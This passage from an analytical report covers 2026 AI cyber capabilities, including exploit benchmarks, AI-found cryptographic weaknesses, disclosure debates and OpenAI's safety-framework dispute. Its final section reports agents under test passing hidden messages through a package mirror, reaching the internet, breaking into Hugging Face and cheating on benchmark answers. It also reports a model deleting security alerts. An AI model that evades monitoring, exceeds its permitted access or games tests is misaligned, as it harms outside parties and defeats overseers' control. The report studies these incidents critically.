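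The network had no active defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3, so UK AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

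### Partners' reports and the curl scan

Companies in Project Glasswing were mostly enthusiastic about Mythos. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, collected several of their reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos to an elite security researcher. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Palo Alto Networks also estimated that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that estimate included OpenAI's models. Epoch AI cautioned that these companies had received free credits from Anthropic and were not neutral.

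Daniel Stenberg, who had no competing product to sell, is the lead developer of curl, a free data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received the access, so someone else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was significantly better than earlier tools. He also praised the report, which described about twenty other bugs with barely any false positives.

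SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* (2026) reports two interpretations. Some experts thought the result showed how secure curl was. Tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already scanned it and prompted 200 to 300 fixes, so the easier flaws were gone. These experts pointed to Firefox, where Mythos had helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities. Others thought a model as powerful as Anthropic described should have found more in curl. Erik Cabetas, a consultant, said several organisations with access to Mythos had told him of results like Stenberg's.

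The scan did not show which of these interpretations was right. Comparing Mythos with the earlier tools would have required running them all on the same version of curl. Stenberg also did not know how much effort a fuller search would have needed. Anthropic had searched OpenBSD with about a thousand runs, while the curl report described a single review in which the model checked its findings by reading the code. Because the scan looked only for flaws, it did not test the claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at exploiting them.

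### Anthropic's exploit tests

The best-known figure for that claim, 181 Firefox exploits against two for Opus 4.6, has an important limitation that Anthropic put in a footnote. The target was a stand-in for the part of Firefox that runs a web page's code. It lacked the browser's process sandbox, which keeps an attacker who takes over that code from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would usually need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. The figure also counts successful attempts, which may have used far fewer than 181 different flaws. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still informative because both models faced the same task, but the result does not show that Mythos could break into 181 users' computers or had 181 ways of doing so.

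In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, published results on three further tests.

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Software scores how far each attack gets. Mythos ran its own code on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the same harness, though one succeeded on two with a private harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified the results.

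ExploitBench partly answers the objection to the Firefox test because it leaves V8's internal sandbox switched on. But even complete success is only like taking over one browser tab. The model would then have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, which was the defence missing from the Firefox test.

On ExploitGym, Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way, so Mythos succeeded in about a quarter of the feasible cases. Anthropic again ran both Claude models, and the tests had the main security defences switched off.

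The third test, Anthropic's own SCONE-bench, tests whether a model can steal funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in a simulation. In the updated version, Mythos exploited all twelve contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. A few valuable contracts can account for most of such a gap, so the dollar figure exaggerates the difference between the models.

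A model tested on known flaws may also have memorised how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos referring to published instructions for a few Linux flaws. The SCONE-bench contracts avoid this problem, since their flaws became public after the models' training data ended. In ExploitBench, one of the benchmark's designers described an attack that he had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Mythos carried it out, although nothing about the technique was public.

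### What Epoch AI's synthesis settled

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them measuring exploitation, into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so models improving at the usual pace would have reached its score in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

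Epoch AI also explained why well-informed people had disagreed. Mythos Preview had two versions: an early checkpoint, saved before training had finished, and the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Some evaluators had tested the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, so critics who called Mythos and GPT-5.5 equal were often right about the version they had in mind. In UK AISI's tests, the version in the April report never finished Cooling Tower, but the partner version later did so in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

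Saturated tests caused further confusion. A test is saturated when leading models score close to the highest possible mark, which can be below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Suppose 5% of the tasks can't be solved. Two models that score 93% and 95% look almost equal, but the second has solved every solvable task, so its score doesn't show how much harder a task it could have managed. Several of the tests people first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were saturated. The gap between the two models became visible when ExploitBench and ExploitGym provided harder tasks.

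The seven-month estimate is less independent than it looks. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and UK AISI's simulated networks, and Anthropic had run Mythos on the first three. Epoch AI also describes SCONE-bench as a set of 405 contracts, but took Mythos's perfect score from the update with twelve. If the other models' scores came from the larger set, the comparison was uneven. Anthropic was still right about exploitation, since the verified ExploitBench results and UK AISI's tests support its claim, and nobody has produced a harder exploitation test on which Mythos failed to stand out.

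Epoch AI could not settle how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, public disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply because of Anthropic's credits and a similar OpenAI programme, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

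Giving old and new models the same code and the same budget would show whether the new ones are better at finding security flaws. Anthropic has run a similar comparison. With one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos caused about 600. On a later version of the test, Mythos caused a crash 76.7% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 61.5% of the time. These figures suggest a real but moderate improvement in finding flaws. However, they come from Anthropic's private tests, a crash is not always a security flaw, and the same number of runs may have cost more with one model than with another.

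Epoch AI thought the main practical gain was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can write one saves its users the time that the small models' users spent reading mistaken reports.

### Later evidence

Epoch AI had inferred from the curl scan that earlier tools had found whatever Mythos could have found, but curl turned out to have many more flaws. According to AISLE, Stenberg's post prompted a flood of reports, and a later release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by AISLE.

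On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE then submitted 29 reports within days, and that curl's team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This was AISLE's strongest result, because Stenberg had published the other tools' failure beforehand and curl's maintainers judged the findings. But Fort did not say which models AISLE had used or what the search had cost, so the result shows that AISLE's whole system did better, but not why. The post also advertised AISLE's audits. In November, the AI developer Cohere acquired AISLE.

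Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity, a rating that curl had given only twice since 2021. Some of these flaws may be in code written after the May scan. Still, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, so it is hard to argue that Mythos found only one because almost none were left.

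That month Anthropic's own scanning service sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all low severity. Another 36 described real bugs that were not security flaws, three described things that were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. The result can't be compared directly with the one from May, because the maintainers had become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability and Stenberg did not know which model Anthropic had used. It still suggests that judging how much a flaw matters, the skill for which Epoch AI had praised Mythos, remained difficult to automate.

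The case for restricting access also began to weaken. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that freely available models had caught up with the leading ones. AISLE's experiments give that argument some support for finding flaws, but it was premature for attacks, since a month later Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models by a wide margin on a simulated network. Cheng and colleagues had themselves predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months, in which case Project Glasswing could only have given defenders a head start.

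## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography, July to December 2026

In late July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted because of its hacking ability, had also found weaknesses in cryptographic methods themselves. Most security flaws are programming mistakes, and correcting the program removes them. A mathematical weakness in a method affects every program that uses it, and the usual remedy, switching to another method, can take years.

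Claims that an AI model has found a cryptographic weakness are in one respect easier to judge than claims about Mythos's exploits, because a mathematician can check a published attack without access to the model that found it. But the developer has to publish the attack first, and from July to December developers showed outsiders less and less. In July Anthropic released an attack with working code. In November it released proofs about an attack that no existing machine could run. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses without revealing what their models had attacked or how.

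### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which a user signs a message with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for additional schemes that would resist attacks by such computers. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review and was one of nine candidates left in May 2026.

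HAWK's security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover a private key, an attacker must find a hidden transformation between two lattices. According to The Hacker News, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would reduce this to a problem with about half as many dimensions, but at the time they did not think their work affected HAWK. Mythos found such a symmetry. Anthropic reported that finding it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that the researcher who supervised the work was not a specialist in lattices.

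| Version | Estimated cost of attack before | Estimated cost after | Has Anthropic run the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | No |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a target for practice attacks, and they meant only the two larger versions for use. The effort needed to attack those two is given as a number of logic gates, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the first row.

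The work needed to attack HAWK-256 fell by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is roughly true of the size of the lattice problem. Measured by the exponents in the table, key strength fell by 28% to 41%.

### Checking the argument and running the attack

Anthropic's code computes a working private key from a HAWK-256 public key, signs a message with it, and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. The expected running time is three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Anyone with such a server can test the attack without understanding the symmetry or trusting Anthropic, by generating a new key, running the code on it, and checking whether the forged signature passes.

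A successful run of the HAWK-256 attack is not direct evidence about the larger versions. If each operation took as long as in that attack, 2^108 operations would take the same server about 5 × 10^17 years. The claim about HAWK-512 therefore depends on the mathematical argument and the estimates of computation based on it, which someone has to read and check.

As part of coordinated disclosure, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It posted the attack to NIST's public forum when it released the papers. Anthropic thanked the designers for helping to verify the result, but did not say whether they had read the proof, run the code or both. On 29 July, The Hacker News found no replies on the forum and no independent run of the attack.

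Later that day, the designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the block size, the main factor in the attacker's workload, and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. Doubling its parameters would have repaired the scheme but made it too inefficient to compete. Their confirmation was strong evidence even without a public rerun, because they knew the scheme best and had the most to lose by agreeing.

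Anthropic's other main result in July, an attack on a weakened version of AES, was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and with its shortest key it scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos found a way to attack a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster than before. The attack still needs about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted with the same key, so nobody can carry it out. Anthropic instead ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured the components on real seven-round AES, and calculated the rest. Mythos devised the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

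Confirming an attack also doesn't show how much of it the model found by itself. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for that, which includes the researcher's prompts for the AES work and a record of the model's reasoning at the crucial stage. Mythos first answered that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and the researcher had to tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. An evaluator who had accepted that answer would have recorded that the model could not do this kind of research.

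Outsiders can test a model's general ability to find weaknesses in cryptography with CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that Anthropic built with several universities. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength schemes in a harder group.

### The lattice papers and the review group

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography based on the work of an internal Claude model. Three support the security of lattice cryptography. The fourth describes how a quantum computer could attack module lattices, which underlie two NIST standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare,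 usually together with an older method.

No quantum computer can run the attack, so outsiders could check only the argument. Anthropic supplied versions of its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical reasoning. This check showed that the theorems are true as formally stated, but it could not show that the formal statements match the ones in the papers, and only AI models had compared the two.

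Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel that assesses advances in codebreaking and advises on how to disclose them. Its 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity and include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM. Two members, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, had also worked with Anthropic on a cryptographic project, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The panel should disclose such ties alongside its findings, though they do not discredit it, since its other members have no such link to that project.

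CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that look better in theory but need too much computation to use at any practical size. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. Older attacks are also far from feasible, but they would need vastly fewer operations.

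The attack is still a theoretical advance because its running time eventually grows much more slowly than exponentially. A module lattice consists of k components, each of size n. For a fixed k, the attack takes about n^(c log n) steps for some constant c. However, n may have to be very large before this is smaller than an exponential such as 2^(n/2).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes n^(16 log₂ n), which equals 2^(16 (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, the old attack takes 2^128 operations and the new one 2^1024. The new attack takes fewer operations only when n exceeds about 4,800. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and increase security by raising k, which also makes the new attack take more operations. They therefore never reach the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

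CIRG expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether they could make it more efficient than the older ones. It advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards at the highest security level they could support, and to combine methods that depend on different mathematics. Anthropic was more pessimistic about the long term, and wrote that the results had lowered its confidence in this type of lattice.

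Anthropic's model had not improved on any attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or on quantum attacks against lattices without the special structure. CIRG took this, together with the supportive theorems, as "meaningful evidence" that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search for attacks, so CIRG asked AI developers to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

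### Two weeks of rumours

Between Anthropic's briefing and publication, people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA, one of the main methods for protecting websites. The claim was false, at least as a description of the lattice papers. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi added to the excitement by posting that he had seen a "very significant" result, but he also wrote that it did not concern RSA.

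The rumours may have started with someone who had seen the papers or had heard about the separate findings that the US government announced two days later. The panel had two weeks to assess the papers, but during that time the public had nothing to check the rumours against. Once Anthropic and CIRG published, anyone could see that the attack did not concern RSA.

### The weaknesses nobody would name

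In a joint statement on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The statement added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice that day. It urged those who run the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). It also called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two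 statements.

An attack can matter to a military network without being an immediate or widespread threat. It might be so expensive that only a few governments could use it, and only against selected targets. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If a secret must last 25 years and replacing the encryption takes five, the secret is at risk if an attack becomes practical at any time in the next 30 years. The risk is much smaller for a password that changes every year.

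The most direct confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse also said the warning was not about the lattice papers. He said the threat would remain in "the domain of national security" and that people need not worry about their bank accounts. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

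The British confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the attack themselves or had accepted an American assessment. If they had only read the assessment, the British confirmation would not be an independent check.

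NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, also said on 3 December that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It called for a faster transition and a reassessment of how long older methods would remain adequate. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that this confidence appears to concern the published lattice papers, so the statement does not explain the secret discoveries.

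In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source and said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

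Two separate discoveries of the same weakness would be good evidence, but the joint statement does not make clear whether both companies found the same one. It also says the companies reported their findings "promptly" but does not give exact dates, so outsiders cannot judge how promptly. In April, Anthropic published hashes to establish the dates of its unreleased reports on software flaws, but the joint statement contains nothing similar.

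The decision to move early is more persuasive because the companies must spend money and effort on it. This suggests that they believe their own findings, though both already had reason to leave the older methods eventually. The NSA's warning is credible for a similar reason, since the agency intercepts foreign communications and wider use of stronger encryption makes that harder. Neither the early move nor the warning shows how serious the weaknesses are.

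### Who should know

On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had gone beyond warnings and asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their work on breaking encryption. The companies, Google to a lesser extent, had been discussing their progress with the NSA and CAISI since the summer. According to the article, they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

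*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises a firmer account from Reuters. Anthropic paused its research in October, and Google and OpenAI paused theirs in November. The NSA also wanted to require security clearances for researchers, limit what commercial models could do, and see new discoveries first. It was unclear how the agency would enforce such rules on theoretical research.

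The case for secrecy is strongest for the method of attack. Nobody used HAWK, so publishing an attack on it put no one at risk, and the designers could withdraw it. If the new weaknesses affect cryptographic methods that websites and governments depend on, publication would help attackers at once, while defenders would need years to replace those methods. Messages an adversary has already recorded would stay vulnerable even after the replacement. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work and complete the attack.

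Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST rather than the NSA should speak for the government. He understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they go public, which leaves everyone else to rely on hints. He also fears a hurried replacement of encryption, which could cost more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

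Many hints emerged in the first week. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from those guidelines that ordinary computers might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word for attacks that may be far from practical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

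These hints weaken the case for hiding the algorithm's name. Foreign intelligence agencies can read Valsorda's analysis, so if it is right, they already know where to look. Companies still lack reliable advice on which systems to replace first, and if the analysis is wrong, they may be hurrying to replace the wrong ones. Naming the algorithm could still help a rival that had not guessed it or was unsure whether to believe the guess.

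Soghoian also doubts that the NSA is the right body to hold the secret, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The companies wrote that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause that binds only American companies could therefore leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

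On balance Soghoian has the better argument about briefings, provided that the cryptographers may publish their conclusions but not the method. A panel such as CIRG could report which algorithms are affected, whether the attack needs a quantum computer, roughly what it would cost and how confident its members are. CIRG did much the same for the lattice papers, but everybody could read that evidence and correct the panel's mistakes, whereas the public would have to trust the panel about a secret attack. The members would also need to be free to disagree publicly, because a panel that needs the NSA's approval to publish would add little to what the NSA has already announced. The November rumours suggest that more briefings could also lead to more leaks.

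### Proving an attack without revealing it

Cryptographers have a way to reduce the need for trust, at least for some claims. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Bernstein and Gregory (2026), in *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs*, explain the standard example, which uses a network of points joined by lines. The prover claims to know a way of colouring the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The proof works as follows:

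1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, for example turning every red point blue and every blue point green, and puts each point's colour in a locked box.
2. The verifier picks one line at random.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat the process with a new random swap each time.

In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours, chosen afresh at random, and so learns nothing about the whole colouring. A prover who has no valid colouring must leave at least one bad line in every round, so with m lines the chance of escaping detection is at most 1 − 1/m in one round and at most (1 − 1/m)^r after r rounds. For a network with 100 lines, a cheating prover would get through 1,000 rounds undetected less than once in 20,000 attempts.

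In principle a prover can do the same for any claim that a computer can check. If an attack on encryption takes little enough computing power to run, an outsider can test the claim more simply by generating a new key, giving the developer only the public half and asking for a forged signature. A valid forgery shows that the developer can break that scheme, and it need not reveal how. Anthropic's HAWK code performs this kind of test, although Anthropic also published the method.

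This simple challenge fails when the attack takes too much computing power to run or needs a machine that does not yet exist. Google faced that problem in March 2026, after its researchers reduced the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says the company consulted the US government and used a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the result without getting "a roadmap for bad actors".

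The proof covered less than the headline claim. According to Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the proof showed that the researchers had a quantum circuit that correctly performed point addition, one repeated step of the attack, within certain resource limits. The paper had to argue separately for the resources needed for the whole attack. The proof also could not show when anyone would build a large enough quantum computer.

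Even the claim about the circuit depended on tests. According to zabuqasem's summary of a later analysis, Google's program tried the circuit on 9,024 sampled inputs. If the prover cannot choose the inputs, passing them all makes it unlikely that the circuit fails on more than about one input in 3,000. This is good evidence that the circuit works, but does not prove that it works on every input.

The weakest part of the proof was the software behind it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, in April, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to forge a proof of a circuit that beat Google's on every measure. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, adds that the forged circuit supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, a basic operation without which the attack could not work. Google fixed the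 code, and the forgery did not undermine its scientific result. But anyone who had accepted the original proof had relied on software that would also have accepted a false one. Bischoff also reports that the secret did not last long.

A similar proof could establish parts of what Anthropic and OpenAI found, such as a faster method for one step of an attack. It would not show whether a model found the method without much help. Proofs like those Anthropic described in November, which tie a response to a particular model, could help show this if they also covered the prompts. Many estimates of the resources an attack needs also depend on assumptions that cryptographers find plausible but have not proved, and a zero-knowledge proof cannot make those assumptions more certain.

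A zero-knowledge proof of the December findings would face a more basic obstacle. Such a proof hides the method but has to state the claim, which would have to identify the encryption under attack. The public could not verify the proof until the companies or the government named the algorithm.

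## GPT-5.3-Codex, and who rules on a developer's own classification

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in the company's safety framework. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported. Critics disputed what the rating required, not the rating itself. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards for such a model that OpenAI had not put in place. Since January, California law had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could be fined if the framework's wording did require those safeguards.

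The rating was precautionary, like Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. One of them, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model breaks into web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for High, scored 87%. The difference is about three successes in 102 attempts (34 tasks with three attempts each). The improvement was clearer in simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one eight, though a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded just once in 16 attempts.

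### The disputed line

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the risk at each danger level and lists the corresponding safeguards. For a High rating in cybersecurity, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside server. The safeguards are meant to protect OpenAI and everyone else from a model that the company's own staff are using.

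OpenAI replied that it required these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it would clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

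OpenAI's reading has some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table, in the description of how a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The heading of the safeguards column includes the term "risk-specific", so one could read each safeguard as a response to the risk described beside it. OpenAI also required no misalignment safeguards for a High rating in biology, which suggests it had a particular danger in mind for cybersecurity.

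The rest of the document fits the critics' reading better. The line about misalignment safeguards in the cybersecurity row contains no condition. Another table already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity line adds very little. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. A developer whose model lacks autonomy would therefore argue this in a safeguards report, with evidence, rather than skip the report.

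The critics were therefore probably right about the text. OpenAI may have described its original intention honestly, but it did so in the document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rules beforehand.

### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this, and relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench and on the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own senior staff.

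Some outside evidence supported OpenAI. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and could not reason coherently from one stage to the next. But OpenAI's own system card reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated networks, and CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. In one scenario, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed that oversight, the model kept trying similar things. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly but was better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo noted that this improvement might weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm.

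None of this shows whether the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. The more serious problem is that OpenAI treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It assumed the model was dangerously good at hacking because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. If doubt justified adding protection against misuse by customers, it also justified adding protection against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI conceded that its existing monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

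Everyone who ruled on these questions worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and decided whether the model met the condition.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it was responsible on 21 July and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

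The test was ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws on which Mythos had done well in the spring. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. It tested the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The running copies of a model, which OpenAI calls agents, worked in isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that fetched packages from outside.

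During training in May, agents that were supposed to work alone had started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. On 26 May one of them used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour, but the managers who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the message board. They had the program rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

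The agents were looking for answers to tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had accidentally left public. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers and then gained administrator-level access to several groups of them. They also obtained some private data. A few agents declined to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

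Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read the public description of ExploitGym and concluded that they would also have to show they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and connected the two events the next day. It had not been running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests, and later calculated that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated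 the research model.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, saw the break-in as confirmation of the February complaint, since these models plainly had long-range autonomy. The break-in shows that the danger described in the disputed row of the table was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy five months earlier. The critics' reading still might not have prevented the break-in, because the row covers large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have argued that a test is not a deployment. The company was already monitoring most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests.

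### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Critics now asked whether the models had reached Critical, the higher of the two levels. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

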